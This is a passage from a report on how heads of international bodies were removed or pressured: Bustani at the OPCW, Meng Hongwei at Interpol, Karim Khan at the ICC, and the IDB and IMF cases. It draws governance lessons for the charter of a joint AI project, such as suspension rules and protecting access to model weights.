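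Thirteen countries that took part in the session are not listed as voting, abstaining or absent. One of them, Moldova, had co-sponsored the motion. They had most likely lost the right to vote, because the Convention suspends it for members that owe two years' contributions, and the Conference had a list of such members.

The rules also required Bustani to estimate the cost of his own dismissal, because the Director-General must prepare a financial report on any proposal that involves spending. He declined in the OPCW's *On the Requirements of Financial Regulation 4.9* (2002), partly because he had a personal interest in the answer. The ambassadors of Algeria, France and Sri Lanka instead estimated the cost at €217,335.12.

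### The charges and the replies

The American representative, Donald Mahley, presented the case against Bustani on 21 April. In *Statement for Special Conference of States Parties*, Mahley (2002) accused him of overspending in 2000, managing money poorly afterwards and giving the Council unreliable information during the financial crisis that followed. He also said Bustani treated the Council with disdain, made arbitrary decisions about staff and damaged morale. Mahley acknowledged that the financial difficulties were not entirely Bustani's doing.

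Bustani blamed the members for those difficulties. The budget for 2000 had counted on one country paying for inspectors to watch it destroy its weapons, but the country did not carry out the destruction as planned, so there were no inspections to charge for. In 2001 some members paid so late that the organization could spend only €56 million of the €59.6 million due to it, and under its rules it had to return the rest. The United States itself owed €1.6 million. Bustani added that auditors had never reported mismanagement, and that every chief financial and administrative officer since 1993 had been an American nominated by Washington.

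These replies answer the financial charges better than the other charges, because clean accounts do not show that a head consults the members or treats staff fairly. Bustani admitted that morale was sometimes low, though he attributed this to underfunding and the lack of promotions. He also admitted that the organization had lost six of the ten staff cases that the ILO Administrative Tribunal had decided. In the most expensive case, he had dismissed an employee for breaching confidentiality, and the organization lost on procedural grounds.

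Mahley's most damaging evidence was a document dated 5 April, which he said Bustani had sent only to the United States. In the passages Mahley read out, Bustani offered to appoint an American "freely chosen by the United States" as his deputy if the special session could be avoided. On the same day, Bustani sent foreign ministers a paper promising to give no major contributor special treatment. Mahley said the offer meant arbitrarily removing the sitting deputy, an Australian, although the passage he quoted said that the deputy's term would soon end anyway. If the quotations are accurate, Bustani was prepared to give the United States a senior post in order to keep his own. But he made the offer to a government that was about to have him dismissed, and the rule against outside pressure exists partly to prevent such bargains.

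The two sides also disagreed about how much warning Bustani had received. He said that the United States first raised its complaints with him in February 2002, and that its representative had publicly thanked him for his "tireless work" in May 2001. Mahley's *Role of the Director-General* (2002), a statement from the day after the dismissal, claims that the United States had explained its view of the post to him in 1998, under which the Convention placed its three organs in a hierarchy. Both accounts could be true, since a government can disagree with an organization's head for years and still thank him in public.

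Other governments shared some of the complaints. A British minister told Parliament in May 2002 that the differences with Bustani were mainly about financial and administrative management (Hansard 2002). The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, also attributed the removal to management concerns among the United States and other members. It could not carry out the full management review it had planned, because OPCW and State Department officials limited its access when it visited The Hague that May.

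No independent body examined the charges before the vote. Bustani had offered to submit to an inquiry, if necessary through the UN Secretary-General, and said that the United States refused. An inquiry would have taken time, but it could have strengthened the American case if the charges were sound. After the vote the Conference's chairman, Heinrich Reimann of Switzerland, thanked Bustani for making the OPCW one of the foremost disarmament organizations, although Switzerland had just voted to dismiss him (OPCW, 2002). Speeches of thanks are often generous, but this one fits badly with the Conference's statement in its decision that the lack of confidence in Bustani was putting the organization in jeopardy.

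### What the record shows about Iraq

Bustani later told journalists that the United States had wanted him removed because of Iraq. If Iraq had joined the Convention, OPCW inspectors could have gone there, and he believed their findings might have weakened the case for the March 2003 invasion.

Documents from 2002 support part of this account. In his letter of 2 April, almost a year before the invasion, Bustani said that his critics counted his attempts to bring Iraq into the Convention among his "ill-conceived initiatives". He had suggested to the Security Council that Iraqi membership might end the deadlock over weapons inspections. He defended these efforts as part of his duty to seek universal membership, and noted that a Security Council resolution had called on Iraq to join.

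These papers show what Bustani was doing and that he already believed it was being held against him, but they do not establish the American motive. Neither Mahley's speech of 21 April nor the Tribunal's judgment mentions Iraq. Bustani's other quarrels with large contributors could also explain the campaign. He told the Conference that one member had tried to make him hand over a copy of every inspection report, and that he had insisted on the same access for inspectors in every country. The United States received many industrial inspections in 2001, after submitting its chemical industry declaration three years late.

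### Why the Tribunal could hear the case

Bustani filed his complaint with the ILO Administrative Tribunal in July 2002. The OPCW argued that the Tribunal could not hear it, and much of *Judgment No. 2232* deals with that objection.

The OPCW first argued that the Director-General was not a staff member. Its rules gave "staff members" a right of appeal but also placed them under the Director-General's authority, and he could not be his own subordinate. His contract did not mention the Tribunal either, though UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural organization, had noticed the same gap in 1999 and added a clause to its own head's contract.

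The judges rejected this argument. Their statute covers "officials", and Bustani was the OPCW's most senior official. He received benefits under the staff rules. The Convention bars "the Director-General, the inspectors and the other members of the staff" from taking outside instructions, which puts them all in the same category of international civil servant. The judges thought that UNESCO's clause removed a doubt about whether its own head could sue, and did not imply that the heads of organizations without such a clause could not.

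The OPCW also argued that staff could challenge only administrative decisions, and that the dismissal was a political decision by the Conference, its highest body. The judges replied that ending an international civil servant's appointment early is an administrative decision "even if it is based on political considerations". The Conference's rank did not exempt it from review when it broke an individual's contract.

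Finally, staff normally had to go through an internal Appeals Council before they could reach the Tribunal. For Bustani, this would have meant appealing to a body set up under his former authority, then waiting for his successor to decide whether the Conference had been wrong. The OPCW agreed that the procedure was unsuitable but said he could have tried negotiation, mediation or arbitration. The judges held that the lack of a suitable internal procedure could not deprive him of access to a court, and let him go to the Tribunal directly.

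### Why the dismissal was unlawful

The judges agreed with the United States and the OPCW that the special session had been convened correctly and that the Conference had broad authority over the Secretariat. But they did not accept that either fact allowed the Conference to dismiss the Secretariat's head for any reason it liked.

The judges found the stated reason, lack of confidence, "extremely vague". Mahley had made specific charges, which Bustani had answered, and the judges were willing to assume that most of the states voting for dismissal agreed with Mahley. But the Conference did not adopt those charges in its decision.

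The judges based their ruling mainly on independence. A fixed term protects the head of an organization from pressure, and they reasoned that this protection would be worthless if the body that appoints the head had "unfettered discretion" to end the term. Dismissal might be justified in exceptional cases of grave misconduct, but only after the head had been able to present a defence "before an independent and impartial body". Bustani had replied to the charges only in letters and speeches to the governments that would vote on them. The judges therefore set the decision aside for breaching both his contract and the general principles of international civil service law.

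Bustani also claimed that the United States had used the Conference for an improper purpose. The judges did not rule on this claim because they had already found the dismissal unlawful on other grounds and had no need to examine his remaining arguments. They did remark, however, that the Conference "felt bound" to act at the insistent request of the United States.

On a strict reading of the ruling, members cannot dismiss a head merely for doing the job badly. Poor budgeting and low morale are not grave misconduct, so the OPCW's members would have had to keep a poor manager until 2005. The judgment does not settle whether a head could challenge a dismissal where the treaty expressly allows it without stated grounds, as CERN's does. The Tribunal based its decision partly on principles common to all international organizations, and a dismissed head could try to use those principles against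 such a clause. The governments could reply that the head accepted the job knowing about the clause.

The independent hearing also takes time, which could be a serious problem for a joint AI project if the head still had access to the model weights. The project's charter could let the governing body suspend the head on full pay until the hearing ends.

### Employment law or politics

Some lawyers welcomed the judgment as needed protection for international organizations. *The Relevance of Bustani Judgment of the Administrative Tribunal of the ILO*, a Brazilian article, treats it as a defence of the organizations' autonomy, meaning their ability to act as more than instruments of their members.

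The legal scholar Jan Klabbers was less comfortable with the Tribunal's reasoning. In *The Bustani Case Before the ILOAT* (2004), he asks whether the judgment was "constitutionalism in disguise", meaning by constitutionalism the placing of legal limits on what an international organization may do. He argues that the Tribunal took a shortcut by removing the political elements from a highly political decision, without admitting it, and reviewing what was left as an employment matter. He still sees the result as support for legal limits in practice.

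The judges had a strong reason not to be more open about the political nature of the dismissal. The OPCW's rules allowed appeals only against administrative decisions, so if they had called the dismissal political, they might have had to turn Bustani away without a ruling. They gained jurisdiction by treating a political decision as an administrative one, which is a weak basis for a principle as broad as the one they announced.

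*Casenote*, another commentary on the judgment, starts from the fact that the chief officer of an international organization is more than an employee. A head who speaks for the organization and negotiates with ministers needs the members' confidence in a way that an accountant does not, which is why the OPCW thought that losing it was sufficient reason to dismiss him. But governments also have far more reason to put pressure on the head than on an accountant. The judges gave the head the same legal protection as other staff. That may have been a mistake, but given the pressure on Bustani, it was probably safer than giving the head less protection.

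Before this case, states had usually dealt with unwelcome heads without dismissing them. Klabbers notes that such disputes tended to die down, or ended when the members declined to reappoint the head, as happened to UN Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali. Sometimes the dissatisfied state left, as the United States did when it withdrew from UNESCO over the way its Director-General, Amadou-Mahtar M'Bow, ran it. It returned only in 2003. The OPCW's members would have had to wait three years for Bustani's term to end. Mahley told the Conference that the United States was not trying to set a precedent, while Bustani warned that his dismissal would set one for every international organization.

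### Compensated but out of office

The OPCW had no permanent head for three months. The Conference had planned to appoint a successor by 10 June, but the Council did not agree on a recommendation until mid-July. On 25 July 2002 the Conference appointed Rogelio Pfirter, an Argentine diplomat, by acclamation for a full four-year term. The State Department welcomed the choice the same day and said it looked forward to working with him as he addressed the organization's "financial and management concerns", according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group.

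The members did not fill the gap in their rules when they appointed Pfirter to succeed Bustani. The OPCW's *Terms of Appointment of the Director-General* (2002) let him resign with six months' notice but contain no rules on whether or how the Conference could dismiss him, and they do not name a court for disputes with him.

By the time the Tribunal delivered its judgment, Pfirter had been in office for almost a year. Bustani had not asked for his job back, so the judges did not have to decide whether to reinstate him while Pfirter held the post. They awarded Bustani the pay he would have received until his term was due to end on 12 May 2005, minus what the OPCW had paid him on his departure. At the net base salary that the Conference set for a successor with dependants, this would come to about $436,000 before allowances and deductions. Bustani had also asked for €1 million in moral damages,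 which he intended to give to the OPCW's programme for developing countries. The judges awarded him €50,000 in moral damages and €5,000 for his costs.

The OPCW had to pay Bustani, so the cost fell on all its members, including Brazil and the six others that had voted to keep him. The American share of the budget was about 22 per cent, or roughly $96,000 of the estimated pay. That sum would hardly deter a government determined to remove an organization's head. Pfirter kept the post even though Bustani won his case.

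## Interpol: a president detained by his own government

Interpol, based in Lyon, helps the police forces of about 190 countries exchange information and trace suspects. In 2018 China ended the tenure of Interpol's president, Meng Hongwei, by detaining him while he was visiting the country. Interpol announced his resignation twelve days after he had left France. There was no vote, whereas the United States had to win one to remove José Bustani in 2002.

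### President and secretary general

Meng was Interpol's president, not its executive head. The constitution in force at the time (Interpol, 2008) divides the leadership between two people. The secretary general hires and directs the staff and administers the budget. The General Assembly, in which every member country has a vote, appoints the secretary general for five years on the proposal of a thirteen-member Executive Committee. The Assembly also elects a president for four years, who chairs both the Assembly and the Committee. The presidency is unpaid and part-time, and is much closer to the role of CERN's Council President than to that of its Director-General.

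The secretary general in 2018 was Jürgen Stock, a German police official. Meng, whom the Assembly had elected in November 2016, was Interpol's first Chinese president and remained China's vice-minister of public security. Such ties were to be expected under the constitution, which required the Assembly to choose presidents "from among the delegates", the people member governments send to its meetings.

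Members of the Executive Committee, including the president, must represent Interpol and not their countries. But the stricter ban on taking instructions from governments covers only the secretary general and the staff, as does member countries' promise not to influence Interpol's officials. Meng could therefore lawfully take orders from a minister in Beijing while chairing the committee that supervised Stock.

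### Twelve days in the autumn of 2018

Meng flew to China on 25 September, according to NDTV. Shortly after he arrived, he sent his wife, Grace Meng, an image of a knife, and she heard nothing more from him. She reported him missing to the French authorities in Lyon, Wilhelm writes in a World Politics Review newsletter.

The disappearance became public on 5 October. Interpol's *Media statement concerning Mr Meng Hongwei* (2018) called it "a matter for the relevant authorities in both France and China" and noted that Stock was responsible for the organization's daily work. Human Rights Watch (2018) criticized the statement for showing no concern about how China was treating Meng. The next day Stock asked the Chinese authorities, through official police channels, to clarify Meng's status. Interpol (2018) now mentioned concerns over the president's well-being.

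On Sunday 7 October, Grace Meng met reporters in Lyon. Moments later China announced that it was investigating her husband for unspecified violations of the law, according to a later interview with her in Egypt Independent. The same day Interpol reported that it had received his resignation "with immediate effect". China then accused him of taking bribes. China's anti-corruption agency, the National Supervisory Commission, was holding him and could keep him for up to six months without access to a lawyer.

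### Whether he resigned freely

Reports differ on how Interpol learned of Meng's resignation. WIC News' *Interpol elects South Korea's Kim Jong-yang as president* describes a letter that Meng sent from China, while Hong Kong Free Press (2018) reports that China told Interpol he had resigned. By then he was almost certainly in custody.

Article 23 of the constitution required the Assembly to elect a replacement if a member of the Executive Committee resigned or died. It did not specify how a president had to resign, or who should decide whether a resignation was valid. Interpol therefore had no duty to verify the letter, but nothing in the constitution prevented Stock or the Committee from asking to speak to Meng before accepting it. There is no public sign that they did. Interpol announced the resignation only a day after asking China about its president's status.

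Stock defended this decision at a news conference on 8 November. He said Interpol had strongly encouraged China to provide more information but had to respect a member country's sovereign decisions. If China reported that Meng had resigned and was "not a delegate of the country anymore", he argued, "then we have to accept".

Stock had a good legal argument, because Article 23 also barred anyone who ceased to be a delegate from staying on the Committee. Governments appoint their own delegates, so any government could end its own national's presidency by removing him from its delegation. China could have done this even if Meng had refused to resign. In October, however, Interpol had cited only the resignation, and Stock added the point about delegates a month later.

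Stock also said he had no reason to suspect "that anything was forced or wrong". This is much harder to accept, because Meng had vanished, his own government was holding him, and his wife had told the press that she feared for him. Human Rights Watch's *Interpol’s Curious Unconcern About Its Disappeared Ex-Chief* (2018) criticized Stock for this remark and urged Interpol to press China for answers. Stock had reasons to be careful, since he needed the Chinese police to cooperate and Interpol's constitution bars it from any political activity. But he could have accepted that the post was vacant and still said that Interpol did not know whether Meng had resigned freely.

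### The contest in Dubai

Kim Jong Yang of South Korea, the senior vice-president, immediately took over as acting president on 7 October, according to Interpol's *Media statement concerning the resignation of Mr Meng Hongwei* (2018). The Assembly was already due to meet in Dubai from 18 to 21 November, when it could elect someone to serve the two years left in Meng's term.

Kim ran against Alexander Prokopchuk, a general in Russia's interior ministry who was also an Interpol vice-president. WIC News reports that a bipartisan group of US senators accused Russia of exploiting Interpol to harass dissidents, and that the United States then declared its support for Kim. Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister, wrote that democratic countries might need to set up a parallel organization if Prokopchuk won. The Kremlin accused the senators of meddling in the election.

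Kim won on 21 November, by a count usually given as 101 votes to 61. Interpol's constitution required two-thirds of the votes cast in the first two ballots and a simple majority after that. Two-thirds of 162 votes is 108, so if the count is right, Kim was seven votes short and must have won after the second ballot. Under the IAEA's two-thirds rule, Prokopchuk's supporters could have blocked him.

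Kim asked governments for their votes while he was acting head, as Cornel Feruta did at the IAEA a year later. This mattered less at Interpol because Kim was acting president for only six weeks and Stock ran the organization throughout.

The objections to Prokopchuk concerned Russia's use of Interpol against its opponents. But as a serving interior ministry officer, he would also have been as exposed to pressure from Moscow as Meng had been from Beijing, and the Russian government could have ended his presidency in the same way.

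### A prison sentence and a claim in The Hague

In 2020 a court in Tianjin sentenced Meng to thirteen and a half years in prison for bribery. The court said he had admitted accepting more than $2 million and abusing his posts in China, including those of vice-minister and head of the maritime police, and that he would not appeal. Grace Meng says he is innocent and that the authorities punished him for pushing reforms within the Communist Party. Outsiders cannot easily check either account. Stock had said in 2018 that the charges had nothing to do with Meng's work at Interpol.

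In April 2019, Grace Meng's representatives also filed a claim against Interpol for the couple at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, according to a statement Interpol gave to Euronews (2019). She argues that Interpol failed to protect her family and was complicit in China's wrongful acts. *Grace Meng, wife of fallen Interpol head Meng Hongwei, sues the police*, in the South China Morning Post, reports that she also accused Interpol of trying to silence her. Interpol called her allegations "baseless" and denied any involvement in what China had done to her husband.

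The arbitration is confidential, as Associated Press' *Wife of arrested Chinese ex-Interpol president sues agency* noted when she announced it. No ruling appears to have become public by early December 2026, so it is unclear whether the arbitrators accepted that an organization owes its president any protection against a member state.

Grace Meng raised the case again when the Assembly met in Hong Kong in 2026. Associated Press' *Wife of jailed Interpol president urges police body to demand proof* reports that she wrote to Interpol's president, Lucas Philippe of France, and to the Executive Committee, asking them to demand proof that her husband was alive and to commission an external inquiry into how Interpol had handled his disappearance. She had not heard from him since the message with the knife. Interpol did not respond to Associated Press. The Chinese foreign ministry replied that his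 rights had been "fully protected" but did not say whether his family could contact him, according to Associated Press' *Esposa de presidente de Interpol desaparecido exige a China pruebas de vida*.

### What a home government can do

Immunity protects an international organization's officials mainly in its host country. Interpol's agreement with France limits what the French authorities may do but does not bind China. Similarly, diplomats' immunity abroad does not shield them from the courts of the state that sent them.

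A treaty can give an official immunity in their home country, but usually only for official work. Romania stopped Dumitru Mazilu, a Romanian preparing a human rights report for the United Nations, from travelling to Geneva. In 1989 the International Court of Justice advised that the UN's convention on immunities protected him even against his own government. Such a rule would have done little to help Meng, because China charged him with taking bribes in his Chinese posts. A government that wants to detain one of its nationals can usually find a charge, possibly a true one, that is unrelated to the international job.

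Interpol's other members had less formal power over Meng than China did. The constitution allowed the Committee to propose the secretary general's removal to the Assembly, but not the president's. Interpol's *Rules of Procedure of the Executive Committee* (2021) now allows the Committee to propose, by a two-thirds majority, that the Assembly end the term of any Committee member, including the president, in exceptional circumstances such as conduct that seriously damages Interpol's reputation. The vote is secret and excludes the member concerned, so eight votes are enough if the other twelve members all vote. This procedure does not prevent a single government from detaining a president.

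Defense One (2018) argued that the Chinese authorities had treated Meng as a wayward party member first and the head of an international body second. Human Rights Watch warned that other institutions with senior Chinese officials faced the same risk. Other governments can also put pressure on their own nationals, and they can do it without arresting anyone. An official may have parents, property or a pension at home, need a passport renewed, or hope for a good post after leaving. Governments can also put pressure on relatives who are abroad. Grace Meng told the Associated Press in France that a caller had warned her that agents were coming for her, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wife of missing ex-Interpol boss says speaking about his disappearance has placed* (2018).

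Other states can also exert serious pressure, as American sanctions on the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court show, but less than an official's home state can. An official can avoid travelling to a hostile foreign country more easily than give up ever going home. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, who lived in Geneva, kept his post at the WHO despite falling out with Ethiopia's government.

Interpol could keep operating without Meng because he did not run it. If a government detained the head of a joint AI project, the project would lose its manager, and the government could press the head to reveal passwords, security arrangements or the capabilities of unreleased models. Other officials who share this knowledge, such as deputies and the staff who guard the model weights, would face the same risk.

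### Three remedies and their limits

A charter could make a resignation valid only if the head delivers it in person to the governing body, outside the head's home country. China would then have had to let Meng travel or do without his resignation. His wife and children were in France, so he could probably have spoken fairly freely there. But China could still have removed him from its delegation, which would have ended his term under Article 23. The rule would also need a time limit, because a head who was ill or in prison could otherwise hold the title for years. Grace Meng has proposed a less strict rule, under which the Executive Committee would independently verify any resignation by a detained official. A meeting in a Chinese prison would have been weak evidence of her husband's wishes, but if China had refused to allow one, Stock could hardly have said that he had no reason for suspicion.

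Interpol already had the second remedy, an automatic acting head. Under its *General Regulations* (2024), the senior vice-president takes over temporarily if the president can no longer serve "for any reason whatsoever". A similar rule let Kim replace Meng without a meeting or a vote. If the rule had applied from the moment Interpol lost contact with Meng, Interpol could have kept working without his resignation and left the post formally open until it had spoken to him. But a smooth handover also makes it easier for a government to get away with a detention, since the other members lose little by accepting it. In a joint AI project, the charter could cut off the director's access to the model weights as soon as the acting director takes over, so that a password obtained under pressure would no longer work.

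A ban on holding national office at the same time would have changed the most in Meng's case. He would have had to leave the ministry before becoming president, and Interpol would have had to drop the rule that its president must be a delegate. China would then have had no lawful way to end his term. It could still have arrested him on his next visit, because the bribery case concerned his posts in China and could have gone ahead after he left them. For Interpol, the ban would mean paying its president or choosing someone retired, and losing the contacts of a serving police chief. A joint AI project would give up much less, since its head would work full time and need a salary anyway.

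## Misconduct inquiries into sitting heads of international bodies

China investigated Interpol's president, Meng Hongwei, over bribes he allegedly took in his Chinese posts. But when staff accuse the head of an international body of misconduct in that job, immunity normally prevents national police from investigating, so the organization has to do it. Its investigators usually report to the person accused. Member states have handled five well-known cases since 2014 in very different ways, dismissing three of the accused and keeping two.

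### Investigators who work for the accused

Most UN bodies have an internal oversight office that audits accounts and investigates complaints. *Review of the state of the investigation function* (Roscher, 2020), a study for the UN system's Joint Inspection Unit, found that the heads of these offices are independent in many ways but still report administratively to the executive head. The offices' budgets and recruitment go through ordinary procedures that management controls. An investigator who wants more staff or another term therefore has reason to be cautious in handling a complaint about the executive head.

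The problem is smaller in UN funds and programmes such as the UN Development Programme, because the UN Secretary-General appoints their heads and can order an inquiry. Specialized agencies such as the WHO have their own treaties and choose their own heads, and only the member states have authority over those heads.

Roscher found that only a few of these agencies had a procedure for complaints against their head, and that most of those procedures had gaps. The International Telecommunication Union's rules specified who would decide whether to open an investigation, but not who would carry it out or rule on the result. At the Universal Postal Union, a council of member states would conduct the investigation, receive its own report and decide the penalty.

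She recommended that every governing body adopt a formal procedure by the end of 2021. An outside body should investigate, and the rules should specify in advance who receives a complaint, when it must go to the outside body and how the member states decide. She also wanted governing bodies to approve the appointment and dismissal of the chief internal investigator, who should be able to open a case without the head's permission.

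The agencies have been slow to follow this advice. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Information Note* (2025), which compares twelve agencies, shows that the International Labour Organization was still developing a procedure almost four years after the deadline. At the UN's industrial development agency, the oversight director reports to the Director-General and also decides whether to investigate the Director-General. The civil aviation and meteorological organizations avoid this conflict by sending complaints directly to the UN Secretariat's investigators, the Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS). Half of the twelve agencies had no rule on who could suspend the head during an inquiry.

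The WHO adopted a fuller procedure in 2025. Its oversight office must immediately pass any complaint about the Director-General to a committee of independent experts. An outside investigator then conducts a preliminary review, the Executive Board decides whether to open a full investigation, and the Assembly makes the final decision. But the oversight director, who reports to the Director-General, still makes the first assessment and can close the case at that stage.

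### Removing the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries people accused of genocide, war crimes and similar offences. Its prosecutor manages a large office and decides which cases to pursue, but does not run the whole court, which also has a president and a registrar. The member states elected Karim Khan, a British barrister, as prosecutor in 2021. They removed him in July 2026, the first time they had removed a prosecutor.

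Article 46 of the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, allows a judge or prosecutor to be removed only for serious misconduct, a serious breach of duty, or inability to do the job. The official must have a full opportunity to present evidence and make submissions. The Assembly of States Parties, in which each member has one vote, then decides by secret ballot. Removing a prosecutor takes an absolute majority of members, currently 63 of 125. Removing a judge takes a recommendation from the other judges, followed by a two-thirds vote of members, currently 84.

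A junior lawyer in Khan's office accused him of coercive sexual behaviour and of pressing her not to pursue a complaint. A former intern later described her own earlier experiences. Khan has consistently denied wrongdoing, and his lawyers told Reuters that he denied "any sexual relationship of any kind" with the junior lawyer.

The first inquiry, in May 2024, ended almost at once. Colleagues had reported the matter to the court's Independent Oversight Mechanism, which answers to the Assembly and not to the prosecutor. The inquiry did not proceed because the woman made no formal complaint at that stage, according to Greatreporter's *‘Brick by Brick’* (2026). She later told CNN that she was "so scared and so worried" that coming forward would affect the court's work, according to Prospect's *Donald Trump versus the ICC* (2026). The watchdog's independence was therefore not enough, since a victim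 may stay silent to protect the institution as well as herself.

After the allegations became public, the Assembly's president, Päivi Kaukoranta of Finland, arranged an outside investigation in November 2024, and OIOS carried it out. Khan stayed in office until May 2025, when he went on leave and his two deputies took over.

He took this leave voluntarily, as ABC Color's *La CPI empieza a buscar fiscal tras la destitución de Khan* (2026) notes. The Assembly's executive committee, the Bureau, formally suspended him only in June 2026, so for thirteen months his absence from an office full of potential witnesses depended on his consent. He objected that the suspension broke the court's rules, according to Birmingham Star's *Suspended ICC prosecutor Khan says decision violated procedures*. The charter of a joint AI project would need to name who can order leave before a complaint is proved.

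### Three readings of the same evidence

The investigators, a panel of judges and the member states disagreed on what the evidence showed. The Iraqi broadcaster Alsumaria reported that OIOS found evidence that non-consensual sexual contact with the woman took place at the office, at Khan's home and on a work trip. The Bureau then asked three judges from outside the court for a legal assessment.

Accounts of the judges' answer differ. IADL's *The ASP’s Vote to Remove ICC Chief Prosecutor Karim Khan* (2026), a protest by an international association of lawyers, reports that the judges unanimously concluded that the facts did not establish misconduct or a breach of duty. Alsumaria reports only that they did not consider the investigation conclusive enough. The first account is close to an acquittal, but under the second, someone else could still weigh the same evidence differently.

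Unlike the judges, the Bureau concluded in June 2026 that Khan had committed serious misconduct. According to a Reuters report based on the Bureau's documents, which Prothom Alo carried as *International Criminal Court members dismiss prosecutor Khan over sexual misconduct allegation*, the Bureau found that he had had an inappropriate sexual relationship with a junior lawyer and recommended his dismissal. This appears to be a narrower finding than non-consensual contact. A supervisor can commit serious misconduct through a relationship with a subordinate even if nobody can prove what she consented to, which may partly explain why the Bureau and the judges reached different conclusions. That explanation does not address Khan's denial that there was any relationship.

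The Assembly met in New York on 24 July. Sierra Leone's motion to make removal harder failed, and the vote took place several hours early, according to WXXI News' *ICC member states vote to remove chief prosecutor Karim Khan* (2026). Eighty-two members voted for removal and 13 against. The other 30 abstained, stayed away or could not vote. At the start of the session, 11 members were liable to lose their votes because of unpaid contributions, according to the transcript in United Nations' *Special session of the Assembly on disciplinary proceedings involving an elected official* (2026).

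The vote to remove Khan passed with 19 more votes than Article 46 requires for a prosecutor. Under the two-thirds threshold that the treaty sets for judges, it would have fallen two votes short and Khan would have kept his post.

Most governments did not reveal how they voted, but France, the Netherlands and Norway had announced in advance that they favoured removal. Norway's deputy foreign minister said that harassment and abuse of power had been proven "beyond reasonable doubt", according to WSOC-TV's *ICC chief prosecutor removed from post over sexual misconduct allegations*. The ILO Administrative Tribunal, which also covers the court's staff, normally applies that standard to misconduct. The Assembly published no detailed reasons, citing the privacy of those involved, according to SunStar's *ICC removes chief prosecutor Karim Khan* (2026).

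Khan had far more procedural protection than José Bustani, who never had the independent hearing that the Tribunal later required. The states accused Khan of specific misconduct, outsiders investigated it, and he made written submissions. His best argument is that the three judges, the most independent people in the process, did not find against him, but a political body then did. The Assembly had never removed an elected official before, so it had to write new rules while the case was under way. Even fair rules are easier to attack when they are adopted for one known defendant than when they are adopted in advance.

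### Sanctions, warrants and the vote

In May 2024, the month of the first inquiry, Khan applied for arrest warrants against Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its defence minister, Yoav Gallant, over the war in Gaza. The United States, which is not a member of the court, later imposed sanctions on him. A Moscow court sentenced him in his absence to 15 years in prison after the ICC issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin. A week before the Assembly's vote, the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, announced a campaign to dismantle the court.

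Each side has used this timing. Israel's ambassador to the UN, Danny Danon, said that Khan had pursued Netanyahu so that the world would ignore the allegations against him. Khan's supporters suggested that his accuser was working for Israel. Prospect describes both stories as misleading, and the second is hard to reconcile with the fact that she hesitated because she feared the court's enemies would exploit her complaint.

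Craig Mokhiber, a former UN human rights official, makes a more careful argument. According to Greatreporter, he objects that a body of states settled a disputed disciplinary case while the court was under exceptional attack from outside, but he does not claim to know what happened between Khan and the lawyer. Palestinian organizations similarly accused the Bureau of political interference. By contrast, a group of staff in the prosecutor's office warned the Assembly against Khan's return. *International Criminal Court Prosecutor's removal* (2026), from the international human rights federation FIDH, welcomed the decision and treated the attacks on the court as a separate matter.

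The pressure on the court is well documented, but there is little evidence that it decided the vote. Removing Khan did not cancel any warrants, since only judges can withdraw them, and it left his office to two deputies whom the United States had also sanctioned. A State Department spokesman welcomed the removal but said it would not change American plans. A government hoping to appease Washington therefore gained little by voting against Khan. Some governments may still have voted against him for that reason, or because they disliked the warrants, but the ballot was secret, so nobody can check.

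### The position in December 2026

The two deputies, Nazhat Shameem Khan (no relation) and Mame Mandiaye Niang, still run the prosecutor's office. Applications for the post opened on 31 October 2026, and the Assembly plans to elect a successor in December 2027, according to the ICC's *Bureau of the Assembly of States Parties launches procedure for the election* (2026). If the Assembly keeps to that date, the office will have gone more than two and a half years without an elected prosecutor at work.

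Khan's lawyer promised after the vote to use every available legal mechanism. In September, Prospect reported that Khan's team was still talking about a challenge, and considered it unlikely to succeed. No ruling had become public by early December. In October, the United States extended its sanctions to the court itself, and it has now sanctioned nine of the 18 judges, according to IBTimes UK's *Marco Rubio Vowed to Dismantle the ICC 'Brick by Brick'*.

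The court plans to check applicants to replace Khan as prosecutor for past misconduct. From February 2027, anyone will be able to report allegations in confidence to the Independent Oversight Mechanism. A similar check on this year's candidates for judge did not finish in time. The Rio Times' *War Crimes Court Weighs Judges, Vetting Gap* (2026) cites the legal commentator Carina Bury, who writes that the Mechanism completed its final report after the committee assessing the candidates had finished its own. The committee could reach no firm conclusion on their character, but the Assembly went ahead with the election, scheduled for its session of 30 November to 7 December. A year should be long enough to avoid the same problem when electing the prosecutor, provided the Assembly waits for the check to finish before voting.

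### A bank president dismissed in six months

The Inter-American Development Bank, which lends to countries in Latin America and the Caribbean, acted much faster. Mauricio Claver-Carone, a former official in Donald Trump's White House, became its first American president in 2020. In the spring of 2022 the Bank's directors received an anonymous complaint that he was having a relationship with a senior aide. Because the complaint concerned the president, the Bank hired the American law firm Davis Polk to investigate.

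The lawyers reported in September that they had found evidence of a relationship that began before the two joined the Bank, and of pay rises for the aide worth more than 40 per cent in about a year. They also reported that Claver-Carone had not cooperated fully. He denied the relationship, called the inquiry unfair and blamed political opponents. On 22 September the 14 executive directors unanimously recommended his dismissal, and four days later the governors, who represent the member countries, voted to remove him with immediate effect.

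His claim about politics had some basis. The United States holds about 30 per cent of the votes, and the Biden administration had inherited a president whom Trump had nominated against the wishes of several members. The US Treasury supported his removal, saying he had refused to cooperate fully and had created a climate of fear. But the directors who recommended it also represented governments that had helped elect him two years earlier.

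The Bank's treaty lets the governors end a president's term by a majority of the voting power without establishing misconduct, so they can act quickly. They still commissioned an inquiry first, which took about six months and gave them a reason that other governments could accept. A deputy then ran the Bank until December, when the Brazilian economist Ilan Goldfajn took office.

### The managing director who stayed

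A year earlier, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) had faced an allegation about its Managing Director's conduct in her previous job. Kristalina Georgieva had been chief executive of the World Bank in 2017, when its staff were preparing *Doing Business*, an annual ranking of countries by how easy they made it to run a company. China would have fallen to 85th place, but it stayed at 78th after staff changed the data.

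The World Bank's board hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine irregularities in the ranking. In September 2021 the lawyers reported that Georgieva and one of her advisers had pressed staff to make changes that would improve China's position. The Bank was then seeking China's support for a capital increase. Georgieva rejected the findings, and her lawyer complained that WilmerHale had told her she was a witness, not a subject of the inquiry.

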